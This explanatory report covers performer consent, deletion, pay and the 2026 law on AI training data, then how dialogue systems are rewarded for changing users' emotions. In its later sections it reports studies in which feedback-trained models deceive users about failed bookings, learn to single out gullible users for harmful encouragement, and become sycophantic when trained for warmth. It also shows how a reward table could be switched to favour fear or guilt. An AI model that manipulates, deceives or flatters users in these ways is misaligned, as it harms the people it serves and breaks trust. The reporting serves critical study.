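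Even a contract that clearly limits reuse may not prevent it. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025), in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, interviewed 20 professional voice actors about their contracts. One had a "No-AI" clause in a video-game contract, but the developers never saw it and synthesised the actor's voice. In another case, the publisher signed a contract exhibit that permitted replication of the actor's voice, but the actor never saw it. Five actors reported hearing their audition recordings in finished work they hadn't been hired for. These are the actors' own accounts, and the sample is too small to show how common such breaches are. But the interviewees had no way to track a file after delivery, so others may have lost control of a recording without finding out.

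### Why deleting a recording doesn't undo it

Even if a company lets a performer withdraw and deletes the file, a model already trained on it does not change.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. At each training step, the computer takes a batch of clips, measures the model's error on them and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it:

new weights = old weights − η × g

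Here g is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the step size. A clip of an actor sobbing contributes to g whenever it is in the batch. Deleting the clip afterwards removes it from the disk but does not change the weights.

An engineer also can't subtract the clip's contribution afterward, because every later gradient depended on weights that the clip had already changed. The straightforward remedy is to go back to a copy of the model from before the clip first appeared and train again without it, which can be extremely expensive for a large model. A developer can plan ahead by dividing the data among several smaller models, so that only the one that used the withdrawn clip needs retraining. Cheaper methods adjust the finished weights to imitate retraining, but it is hard to prove that they have removed all of the clip's influence.

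Withdrawing consent can still keep a clip out of the next model. It is far more useful when a product depends on one person. A company that built a voice from a single performer's recordings can stop offering that voice, but it has no equivalent way to remove one person's contribution from a general model trained on thousands of people.

In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete photos it had wrongly kept and the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A performer who has signed an irrevocable licence would find it much harder to get that result, because the company can cite the signed licence.

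### Helping to produce attachment or desire

An actor who agrees to "train AI" may expect the recordings to improve a voice assistant. The same recordings could help a companion chatbot keep eye contact with a user, sound hurt when the user leaves and seem to want them back. It is unclear whether the actor has agreed to that use.

One can reasonably argue that performers and annotators have consented to the emotional effects of their work. An actor sells a performance and doesn't usually approve its effect on each viewer. The user never learns who the performer was, so nobody will think that T or an xAI tutor is in love with them. And if a company had to list every emotion a model might produce, it could hardly train a general model.

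Performers distinguish between kinds of work that use the same skills. Hollywood's union contracts require advance written consent for nude and sex scenes, even from actors who have already accepted the part. One voice actor in the study by Sharma and colleagues had voiced an ordinary anime character that later appeared in AI-generated pornography. The actor said that it "reflects badly on me" and that they had never consented. The damage to the actor's reputation was worse because people could trace the character to them, but a person can also object to helping with something when nobody will ever know they helped.

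So an agreement that mentions only training AI probably doesn't cover producing romantic attachment or sexual desire in strangers, at least when the company already has such a product in mind. The company could disclose that plan in one sentence. If it might think of such a product later, it could ask again then, or offer a form at the outset that lets people exclude romantic and sexual uses while agreeing to the rest. xAI could do either without much difficulty because its contributors were on its own payroll. It would be harder for a company that buys recordings through a firm like Handshake and may never deal with the performers.

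### Can anyone own a way of smiling?

Meta's licence protects a participant's specific face and voice. Jessica feared a different use. A company could scan a few Asian actors and generate an Asian avatar that is "believable as human" but not recognisable as any of them. She thought that nobody could sue over it and that the company would no longer need to hire any of the actors for an advert.

The law mostly supports her reading. Performers' rights over their likeness generally depend on whether someone can recognise them. Sharma and colleagues point out that in the United States, copyright protects a particular recording and not the voice itself. Courts have sometimes gone a little further. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over an advert with a sound-alike, but the ruling concerned the deliberate imitation of a distinctive and widely known voice to sell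 a product, and very few background actors would qualify. Adam Harvey, a researcher who helped create a site that catalogues face-recognition datasets, expects actors to argue eventually that their tiny, fleeting facial expressions are also part of their likeness.

An expressive style would be a strange kind of property. Actors learn by watching other actors, and if one of them owned a particular way of holding back tears, the others would not be free to use it. It would also be nearly impossible to show whose half-smile an avatar had learned. But an expressive style clearly has a market value when a company wants one person's in particular. Nuance Labs, for example, built its persona Emma on a single actress. A contract can set a price for a performer's style and limit its use without giving anyone a monopoly on a facial expression. This makes it all the more important that the performer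 understands the contract.

### The case for taking the money

T has considered that the research might one day replace actors. He told Guo this would upset him, but that the companies would probably have found "a sneakier way" to get the data without people's consent if he hadn't taken part. He also said that "they paid really well" and that the session had felt like an acting workshop.

The two-hour minimum came to $300, which compares well with the union rate that Guo gives as roughly $200 a day. That rate is about what background actors earned and much less than the minimum for a speaking part. Julian Posada, who studies platforms and labour at Yale, sees companies moving from scraping public data towards recruiting people who sign forms and are paid. Compared with scraping, the Realeyes study is an improvement, despite its broad licence.

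Each person's contribution is also tiny. In the large Meta corpus that Agrawal and colleagues describe, the average participant appears in just under two hours of conversation and accounts for about 0.02% of the footage. It is hard to argue that someone with a share that small is responsible for a lonely user's attachment to a chatbot or deserves a large part of the profits.

All of this seems right, but contributing a small share of the data is a poor reason for refusing to let someone leave. If one person's data hardly matters, the company loses little by removing it from the next training run. The argument also fails for a product like Emma, which depends on one person. And small contributions add up to a system that affects people who never signed anything. An actor who turned Realeyes down would face the same competition from avatars as one who accepted. Individual consent can't address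 that kind of harm, which is one reason actors bargain through a union.

### A fee or a royalty

Performers who license an identifiable voice can earn much more than those who record for a general dataset. Victoria Lynn Carroll, a voice-over artist, spent about a day on each of two AI clones of her voice. According to Royle (2026), in *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice*, Carroll earns a commission whenever an app uses her voice to answer a question, for a total of more than $4,500 a month. That is about $150 a day, as much as Realeyes paid for an hour of acting. Carroll had feared training her own replacement and still does, but says the income has made up for the work she has lost.

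Carroll is a success story, and Royle warns that people without her experience should expect much less. One interviewee in the study by Sharma and colleagues was the original male voice of a major company's voice assistant. He received a session fee and a yearly payment for not working for competitors, and his contract covered technology "now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He later learned from his daughter and a friend that the company was renting his voice to other firms, and it appeared in commercials and a video game without extra pay for him. He renegotiated but is still paid at a much lower rate than the assistant's female voice, who reportedly earns about $250,000 a year.

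No Film School, a website for filmmakers, argues that actors should receive a payment each time someone uses their recorded data, like the residuals they get when a broadcaster repeats a show. This is straightforward for a cloned voice, because an app can count the replies it speaks, but much harder for T's two hours of improvisation, which are used to train the model along with everyone else's. No one can tell which of an avatar's sentences his recordings influenced. A company could still put a fixed share of revenue into a fund and divide it among the performers by hours recorded. This would be crude, but the payments would continue for as long as the model makes money.

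xAI's licence was royalty-free, so staff had no claim to a share of what the avatars earned. The company evidently knew how to put a price on personal data, because in 2026 it offered employees $420 for their tax returns, to improve Grok's tax advice. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026), it still hadn't paid two months later.

### The strain on the people who supply and label feelings

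Annotators rarely have to hand over images of their faces, but the work can still harm them. In the best-known case, Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing firm Sama, had read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture to help OpenAI build a filter for harmful text. They took home between about $1.30 and $2 an hour, and those who spoke to the magazine said the work had scarred them mentally. We can't infer from their experience what it is like to label ordinary conversations for sadness or joy, which is surely much milder most of the time.

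The crowd workers who wrote the conversations in the emotional dialogue datasets EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv had to draw on their own feelings. Many of those seeking help in ESConv still had the problem they were describing, so they were paid to talk for half an hour about something that was still distressing them. Some may have found it a relief to talk, but the supporters had to stay patient with one stranger's troubles after another.

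When Meta had actors perform bullying so that ordinary participants wouldn't have to, it moved the strain onto people with some training for it. That is reasonable if the actors knew beforehand what they would have to perform. Consent for this kind of work mainly concerns the session, so it is easier to get right than consent to unknown future uses. A company can describe the worst material in advance, let people skip a scene or stop without losing pay, and make counselling available afterwards. Paying by the task discourages workers from stopping, because they earn nothing while they recover.

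### What the rules protect in 2026

The strongest American law on this is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to give written notice of the purpose and duration, and to obtain a written release, before collecting a voiceprint (Loevy, *Meta BIPA Complaint*, 2026). Loevy is the law firm behind nine class actions that journalists, podcasters and voice actors brought in May 2026 against Meta, Google, Amazon and other companies, alleging that the companies trained voice models on the plaintiffs' recordings without asking. Besides money, one suit asks that Google destroy the voiceprints, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*.

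These cases could fail because the Act covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry, and a sound recording or video isn't automatically either. Meisel (2026) reports in *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* that experts expect the outcome to depend on whether the voiceprints can identify people. The first settlement over voiceprints under the Act, reached in 2023, was for $300,000 and involved 330 warehouse workers whose voices Whole Foods had allegedly used to verify their identities. That use is very different from teaching a model only what grief sounds like.

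The Act would have mattered more for the Meta licence, which allows Meta to make templates of faces and voices. For people in Illinois, a company must destroy such templates once it has achieved the original purpose or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first. That is hard to reconcile with rights in perpetuity. The Act offers less help to employees, because its definition of a written release includes one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". An employer could therefore tell its staff to sign or leave and still comply, as long as it gave proper notice.

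European data protection law is stricter about pressure to consent. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and freely given, people can withdraw it at any time, and regulators doubt that employees can usually give it freely. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, and a company can often rely on another legal ground instead, such as a contract. Since Realeyes is in London, the British version of these rules probably applied to its sessions in Los Angeles too.

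The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has won detailed rules about digital replicas, which are recognisable copies of a performer, but much less about training. In its answers to members about the 2023 studio contract, SAG-AFTRA acknowledged that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. It also left consent to training for later, depending on what the courts and the Copyright Office decided. The 2026 contract, which members approved by more than 91% according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, makes a start. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the main terms:

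- A studio that sells an outside company a licence to train a public, commercial generative AI system on performances must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the deal, including "remuneration, if any". Performers get no veto.
- A studio needs a business reason for scanning a performer to make a replica, but doesn't have to volunteer what the reason is.
- Studios may not use fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film. The clause doesn't mention faces or voices.

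The contract binds studios, so it wouldn't have covered Realeyes, xAI or Handshake. It treats a replica differently from a "synthetic", an AI-generated performer that resembles no one in particular. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, explains that a replica comes with pay and consent rights because it derives from a real performer's voice and likeness, though he sees "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". Studios must bargain with the union before using a synthetic, but the people whose performances trained it have no individual right to refuse or be paid.

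State replica laws draw a similar line. California and New York won't enforce certain contract terms that let a company replace someone's work with a digital replica if the terms lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union. Tennessee protects a person's voice as well as their name and image. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the NO FAKES Act, which would create a national right in one's voice and likeness (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Such a right would help an xAI tutor whose face appeared on an avatar, but it would probably do nothing for one whose expressions were used to train an anime character to look hurt.

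## How a dialogue system is trained to change a user's feelings

Developers have three main ways to make a dialogue system change how its users feel. They can instruct a model to produce a feeling in the user, train it to imitate conversations that had the intended effect, or reward it during training when a real or simulated user moves towards the target emotion. Many systems combine these methods.

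### Instructions and imitation

Giving the model instructions is the method that takes the fewest resources, and Dragut and colleagues used it for their talking robot. The prompt in *RLVER* gives the model the role of a friend whose goal is "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". Either goal is enough, and a reply can make someone feel closer to a chatbot without making them feel any better. Engineers can also use steering, which adjusts the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing the instructions.

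Since instructions don't change the model's weights, a developer can pick a new target emotion for every conversation. But instructions may have little effect. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, told a booking assistant running on GPT-4o-mini to consider users' emotions and respond appropriately. The average sentiment of simulated users, on a scale from −1 to +1, rose only from 0.229 to 0.230. The researchers suspect that this assistant put so much into a few long replies that it had little chance to adapt, so other assistants may respond better to the same instructions.

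Imitation does change the weights. The developer trains the model to predict what the human helper wrote in recorded conversations, one word at a time, by minimising

loss = −Σ log p(next word | everything before it)

The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to the words the helper actually used. The formula has no term for anyone's feelings, which affect training only through the choice of conversations. Liu and colleagues, for example, kept mainly the ESConv chats in which distress had fallen. The model learns to imitate all of a supporter's lines in a chat, even if most were clumsy and only one helped.

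### The reward loop

Reinforcement learning brings the user's reaction into training. The loop has four steps:

1. The model writes a reply.
2. A real or simulated user responds.
3. A classifier, or the simulator itself, turns the response into a number, the emotion reward.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

In its simplest form, the last step is

new weights = old weights + η × A × ∇ log p(reply)

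Here ∇ log p(reply) is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of that reply, and η is again the step size. The advantage, A, is how much better the reply scored than expected. The update makes the reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, built an early version for a bus-information service. To train their sentiment detector, they labelled 517 turns from 50 recorded dialogues, of which 254 were neutral, 253 negative and only 10 positive. With so few positive examples, a reward based on that detector could teach a system to avoid annoying users but could hardly teach it to delight them. Avoiding annoyance was roughly their goal, and the system trained with this reward finished more tasks in fewer turns with a simulated user.

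For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues, including Rosalind Picard, put more than 40 chatbots online and collected about 46,000 exchanges with real people. They calculated rewards from users' replies, including signs of laughter and positive sentiment, and trained new models on the stored exchanges. They avoided training on live conversations because strangers might have taught the chatbots to be abusive.

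One of their rewards encouraged questions. A model trained on rewards alone asked nothing but questions, made each as long as the system allowed, and produced lines like "where did you say to me?". The team's remedy was to add a penalty for drifting away from normal language, so that each word earned

reward / c + log p(word) − log π(word)

where p is the original language model's probability for the word, π is the new model's, and c sets how much the reward counts. A word that the original model would almost never use has a very negative log p, so only a large reward can justify it. A model trained this way wished its user a great day, and the user called it very sweet. The penalty discourages nonsense, but it does much less against flattery, which is perfectly normal language.

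### Positive-emotion distance

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, used ESConv to train an emotional-support chatbot, SUPPORTER. Its emotion rewards depend on f(text), the score for positive emotion that a ready-made classifier gives to a piece of text. The first reward compares the chatbot's reply, y, with each of the user's messages so far, c₁ to c_T:

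r₁ = Σ cos(π/2 × t/10) × [f(y) − f(cₜ)], for t = 1 to T

T is the current turn, up to a maximum of 10. The cosine gives the user's first message a weight of 0.99 and the tenth a weight of 0. But the sum gains a term at every turn, so the total weight rises from 0.99 at turn 1 to 4.35 at turn 5 and 5.85 at turn 10. If all the user's messages score 0.1, a cheerful reply that scores 0.9 receives 0.79 at turn 1 and 3.48 at turn 5. This fits the researchers' view that a supporter should begin with empathy and work up to encouragement.

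The second reward compares the reply with the user's next message:

r₂ = cos(π/2 × T/10) × cos(π/2 × |f(y) − f(c_next)|)

It is highest when the two are equally positive. Zhou and colleagues wanted the match to become closer as the conversation went on, but the formula gives the match less weight at each turn and none at turn 10. The full reward also includes two scores for coherence, k₁ for fitting the conversation so far and k₂ for fitting the user's next message:

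total = 0.1 × r₁ + r₂ + 0.1 × k₁ + k₂

Neither emotion reward measures a feeling that the chatbot caused. SUPPORTER can raise r₁ by sounding happy, because f(y) scores the chatbot's own wording. The user's next message in r₂ comes from the recorded conversation, where the user was replying to a human supporter.

The training still seems to have helped. Three crowd workers acted out 100 distressing situations with both SUPPORTER and an earlier ESConv chatbot. They found SUPPORTER more supportive in 59% of comparisons and less supportive in 34%, though they were only pretending to need support.

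### The emotion advantage

LUSTER, the booking system that Feng and colleagues built in 2025, does use a reaction to its own replies, although a simulated one. At each turn during training, it samples six alternative replies. For each one, a user simulator produces the user's next message and an emotion, e. A mapping, M, turns the emotion into a score of +1 if it is positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The reward, which the researchers call the emotion advantage, is

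r = (M(e) − mean) / σ

where the mean and the standard deviation, σ, come from the scores of all the sampled replies.

Suppose there are four replies instead of six, and they score +1, 0, 0 and −1:

mean = (1 + 0 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0

σ = √[(1² + 0² + 0² + (−1)²) / 4] = √0.5 = 0.71

rewards = +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41

Training makes the first reply more likely and the last less likely. The emotion reward doesn't change the likelihood of the middle two. If all four had received the same score, σ would be zero, and the researchers would discard the set because training depends on differences between scores.

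Because the reward is relative, a harmless reply can be penalized heavily. If the scores are +1, +1, +1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and σ is 0.43, so the three pleasing replies get 0.58 each and the neutral one gets −1.73. That is a bigger penalty than the upsetting reply received in the first set. Once a model pleases its simulated user most of the time, training pushes it strongly away from neutral replies.

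Feng and colleagues tried the emotion reward alone and together with a reward for completing the task:

| Version of LUSTER | Simulated sentiment | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without emotion labels | 0.327 | 54.4% |
| Imitation with emotion labels | 0.342 | 54.7% |
| Emotion labels plus emotion reward | 0.404 | 49.0% |
| Emotion labels plus both rewards | 0.352 | 58.0% |

The version that pleased simulated users most was also the worst at getting them what they had asked for. It also made more factual errors, omitting or inventing details in 2.19% of cases, compared with 1.50% for the version trained by imitation with emotion labels. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different underlying model, the emotion reward alone raised task success from 47.5% to 49.8%. Training a system to please users therefore doesn't always make it worse at its task, but a developer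 can't assume that happier users are getting better service.

If the earlier system that Feng and colleagues described in 2024 had earned a point for every satisfied turn, it could have collected more points by dragging out the booking. The researchers therefore shifted the scale so that a satisfied user earns 0, a neutral one −2 and a dissatisfied or abusive one −4. A pleasant but unnecessary turn then gains nothing, and the separate task reward subtracts a point for it. A company that makes money from long conversations might not want this safeguard.

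### The same algorithm with another target

LUSTER's algorithm increases whichever emotions have high scores in M, a short table that a developer can edit. The algorithm itself does not favor happiness. The simulator's seven emotion labels include "fearful" and "apologetic", so a developer could set the table to reward either one.

In the example below, a user needs a train to the airport and might miss a flight. The replies and reactions are invented, but the rewards follow the formula.

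| Sampled reply | Simulated reaction | Reward when satisfaction scores +1 and fear −1 | Reward when fear scores +1 and satisfaction −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8:10 gets you there with an hour to spare | Satisfied | +1.41 | −1.41 |
| What day are you travelling? | Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| There are 19 trains to the airport | Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| People often miss flights on this line, so book now | Fearful | −1.41 | +1.41 |

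Only the scores for two labels have changed, but training now favours the reply that frightens the user. The simulator, the normalisation and the update rule are the same.

A developer could target guilt in a similar way. The nearest label is "apologetic", and a system rewarded for making users apologetic might learn to remind them how many times it had already searched. The developer of a companion app could add a label for feeling guilty about logging off. The developer would need a simulator that reacts plausibly to such replies, and success with simulated users wouldn't prove that real people felt afraid or guilty. Changing the rewarded emotion could also have a good use, such as training a character in a horror game.

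In the ethics statement of their 2024 paper about booking trains and restaurants, Feng and colleagues say that their system "learns how to manipulate human emotional state". This describes the training objective accurately and is unusually frank for a paper on that subject. Engineers often use "manipulate" to mean little more than "change", so the researchers aren't necessarily admitting wrongdoing. They add that this could raise ethical concerns even though they trained the system to elicit positive emotions, and that using it in more complicated real situations would require greater deliberation.

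### Scoring a whole conversation

LUSTER's emotion reward is based only on the next reply, while *RLVER*, from the Chinese company Tencent, scores whole conversations. In RLVER's simulator, the language model DeepSeek-V3 plays a user with a personality, a background, a stated goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 writes out the user's thoughts and updates a mood score between 0 and 100. The conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the reward is the final mood score divided by 100.

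Training raised a small open model's average score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the much larger GPT-4o's 79.9. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. In everyday chat, the model improved less, from 37.8 to 62.1, compared with GPT-4o's 80.9.

The V in *RLVER* stands for "verifiable", a term borrowed from mathematics and coding, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Here it means that the score follows from reasoning steps someone can inspect, not that anyone checks whether a person felt better. The simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships, which is some reassurance. But DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from learning which replies score well with that particular model.

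During training, the model used much more praise and empathy, while advice remained rare. *RLVER* interprets this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. It could also mean that praise raises the simulated user's mood score too easily. A warm conversation that never mentions the court deadline is a poor result for someone facing eviction, even if it earns a high mood score.

The simulator's temperament also had a large effect. The researchers built a more reserved and demanding version, which accepted 33% of the model's supportive strategies instead of 52%. Training with it produced a score of 66.4 instead of 79.2. A variant that didn't reason before replying scored 19.8 after training with the demanding simulator and 61.7 with the easier one, perhaps because the demanding simulator gave such a weak model too few successes to learn from. A developer who wants good results therefore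 has a reason to choose a simulated user who is fairly easy to cheer up, though real users may be harder to cheer up.

### Where the scores go wrong

Simulated users often behave differently from real ones. LUSTER's simulator scores 0.52 out of 1 at predicting which of seven emotions a user will show, on a measure that counts rare and common emotions equally. It also writes fuller messages than people do. In a paid trial, for example, one person opened a conversation with just the word "Train".

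Differences between simulated and real users can make a system look worse than it is. When Feng and colleagues added emotion to their 2024 system, task success with simulated users fell from 55.6% to 53.1%, which was not a statistically significant change. With real users, it rose from 79.8% to 91.7%. In the later trial of LUSTER, people rated their feelings after using the system at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for the version without emotional training. With fewer than a hundred ratings for each version, the difference could easily be due to chance.

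Classifiers can fail differently, by mistaking the topic of a message for the feeling behind it. Someone who writes "I finally cried about Dad's funeral, and I feel lighter" is feeling better, but a classifier may label the message as sad because it contains "cried" and "funeral". A detector trained on as little data as Shi and Yu's could even learn to associate a particular bus stop with anger if a few angry passengers happened to mention it. The classifier in SUPPORTER is right about 66% of the time.

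If talking about death lowers the score, a system can raise its reward by changing the subject. SUPPORTER's replies fitted the preceding conversation less well than those of the earlier ESConv chatbot, but Zhou and colleagues consider a small loss of coherence acceptable if it moves the conversation away from negative topics. That is sometimes reasonable, but a grieving person may want to keep talking about the death. Zhou and colleagues also found that an older empathy model got high positivity scores by repeating stock lines such as "I am glad I could help you".

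Most of these rewards also favour quick relief. LUSTER's emotion reward stops at the user's next message, and *RLVER*'s stops after ten turns at most. Suppose someone is dreading a difficult talk with their partner. Telling them it can wait would probably improve their mood at once. Helping them prepare might make them more anxious tonight and much happier next week, but only tonight's mood would affect the reward. A developer could ask users how they feel a week later, but would then have to work out which of many replies had affected their mood.

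### Learning which users to target

A thumbs-up often reflects how a reply made someone feel, although it doesn't reward emotion directly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns when such clicks become its reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and give feedback. Over several rounds, they trained the model to make replies with good feedback more likely and those with bad feedback less likely.

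The experiments covered four situations. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that supported them. In another, a booking failed and the user couldn't see that it had. The other two involved advice about risky choices and questions about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared in all four within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

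Real users would rarely all reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Only those whom the prompts described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from context and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did the same when the prompts didn't describe these users as gullible.

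Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, with limited success. They added standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, but the therapy chatbot remained harmful even as its scores on safety tests improved. They also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but the booking assistant switched from lying to talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

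When the researchers had a similar model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent. But it suggests that a developer who checks the reasoning for malice might not find any.

The experiment shows what this kind of training can do, but not how often it happens, because the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, simulated every user, and admit that their setup for risky choices was unrealistic. They argue, plausibly, that a small minority of real users who reward bad advice would be enough to produce the same result.

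Five months after the paper came out, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Users' clicks were one of several new influences on its training. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that the update singled out susceptible people. Flattery that reaches everyone is fairly easy to notice, but if a model misbehaved with only one user in fifty, complaints would be rarer and much easier to dismiss.

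### Warmth and accuracy

Training a model by imitation can have its own side effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher studied this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in 2025). They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge.

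The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by an average of 7.43 percentage points, which is a large increase given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for trivia. It widened to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one of the researchers' examples, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

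To check whether any retraining would do the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. These cold models ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer. Warm replies were also shorter, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after accounting for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. Warmth therefore seems to be the main cause, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too.

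All five models date from 2024, and companies may train newer ones more carefully. The questions also had clear right answers, unlike most of what people discuss with a companion chatbot. But the result matters for emotion rewards because the usual tests didn't detect the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals in mathematics and general knowledge, except that the smallest did worse in general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. *RLVER* similarly reports that its best model's mathematics score fell only from 77.8 to 76.6, but that score doesn't measure whether the model would correct a sad user who was wrong about their medication.

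Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. LUSTER already uses a similar combination of rewards, and adding the task reward raised its success rate from 49% to 58%. Combining rewards is easier for a booking system, because a program can check whether the user got the right train. A developer of a companion chatbot would first have to decide what counts as a good answer to a lonely user, and then find a way to score it.

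## Experiments on what users feel and do

A reward from a simulated user is only a guess about how real people will react. Testing it requires asking people what they feel and watching what they do. Three experiments did this with a robot designed to produce a target emotion, a chatbot that invited friendship, and companion apps whose users were trying to leave. Trials of therapy chatbots add evidence about systems designed to provide relief.

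### A robot with a target emotion

In their talking-robot study, Dragut and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the robot's lines. They prompted it to steer towards whatever was likely to trigger the target emotion, without naming that emotion, and to continue until it judged that the user had felt it or until five exchanges had passed.

Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two conversations of about five minutes with the robot. They reported their feelings before the first conversation and after each one, using a chart based on valence and arousal. After each conversation they also said which emotion they thought the robot was meant to evoke.

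Of the 20 people, nine started out calm and seven attentive. In the first conversation, the target emotion was surprise for seven people, disgust for five, anger for three, sadness for two, happiness for two and fear for one. Afterwards, the most common feelings were attention (five people), sadness (three) and calm (three). In the second conversation, the target was happiness for everyone, and 12 people said they felt happy.

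The apparent success with happiness is uncertain because the study had no control group who talked to a robot without a target emotion. A friendly chat might have pleased just as many people. The happiness round also always came second, when people had got used to the robot. The unpleasant targets were harder to reach. Only one of the 40 conversations ended with someone reporting disgust, so at most one of the five attempts at disgust worked. The robot's lines for disgust included a remark that some insects eat carrion, and one participant said that they loved insects and collected them.

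People also misidentified the emotion the robot was meant to produce. In ten conversations aimed at happiness, they thought the target was fear, disgust or surprise. These counts are only a rough guide, because Dragut and colleagues list two conversations in which people mistook a target of fear for surprise, although fear was the target only once.

Participants rated the robot's empathy at 4.0 out of 5 after the first conversation, when most of the target emotions were surprise or unpleasant ones, and at 3.9 after the happiness round. So a robot told to disgust or anger people seemed about as caring as one told to cheer them up. The attempts may have been too weak to notice, but users can't infer from a system's apparent empathy that it was designed to produce a pleasant feeling.

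The researchers also tested whether software could detect what people felt. A program that analysed faces matched people's own reports in five of 21 cases (23.8%), compared with the 16.7% expected from guessing among its six emotions. Those 21 cases include only reports of emotions the program could label. The program labelled 25 of the 40 faces as disgusted or angry, probably because people look serious when they concentrate, which Dragut and colleagues call the "poker face" effect.

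Analysing the text of the conversation did better, correctly identifying the feeling in 18 of 40 reports (45%). But 14 of those reports were of happiness, so a program that always answered "happy" would have scored 35%, and 67% on the 21 reports used for the face program. The text analysis recognised happiness well but missed attentiveness in seven of the eight people who reported it. It also tended to confuse the emotion of the topic with what the person felt while talking about it, as when someone described an old fright that now seemed funny.

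These errors matter because the prompt instructed the model to stop once it classified the user as having felt the target emotion. If the model's classifications during the conversation were no more accurate than the text analysis, it could easily have kept trying to sadden someone who was already sad.

### A measured dose of friendliness

The robot study had 20 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how much a system's behaviour changes people's feelings. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford designed much larger trials to measure this effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they varied a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour, which included humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience.

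To control the dose, they used a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which engineers add to the activations at one layer:

steered activations = activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. Adding one copy of the vector (λ = 1) made the chatbot warm and personal, and subtracting one copy (λ = −1) made it cold and formal. At λ = 0, it behaved as usual. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, and its weights stayed the same throughout.

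The researchers trained the vector on 15,896 examples, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. For each example, training set d to +1 or −1 at random, added d × v to the activations and adjusted v to reduce

loss = −log σ(d × β × [Δ seeking − Δ avoiding])

Δ seeking is how much the addition changes the log probability of the relationship-seeking reply, and Δ avoiding is the same measure for the relationship-avoiding reply. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. A vector of zeros changes nothing, so its loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If adding v raises the seeking reply's log probability by 4 and lowers the avoiding reply's by 6, the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 10), or 0.31. Because d can also be −1, training also adjusts the vector so that subtracting it makes the model colder.

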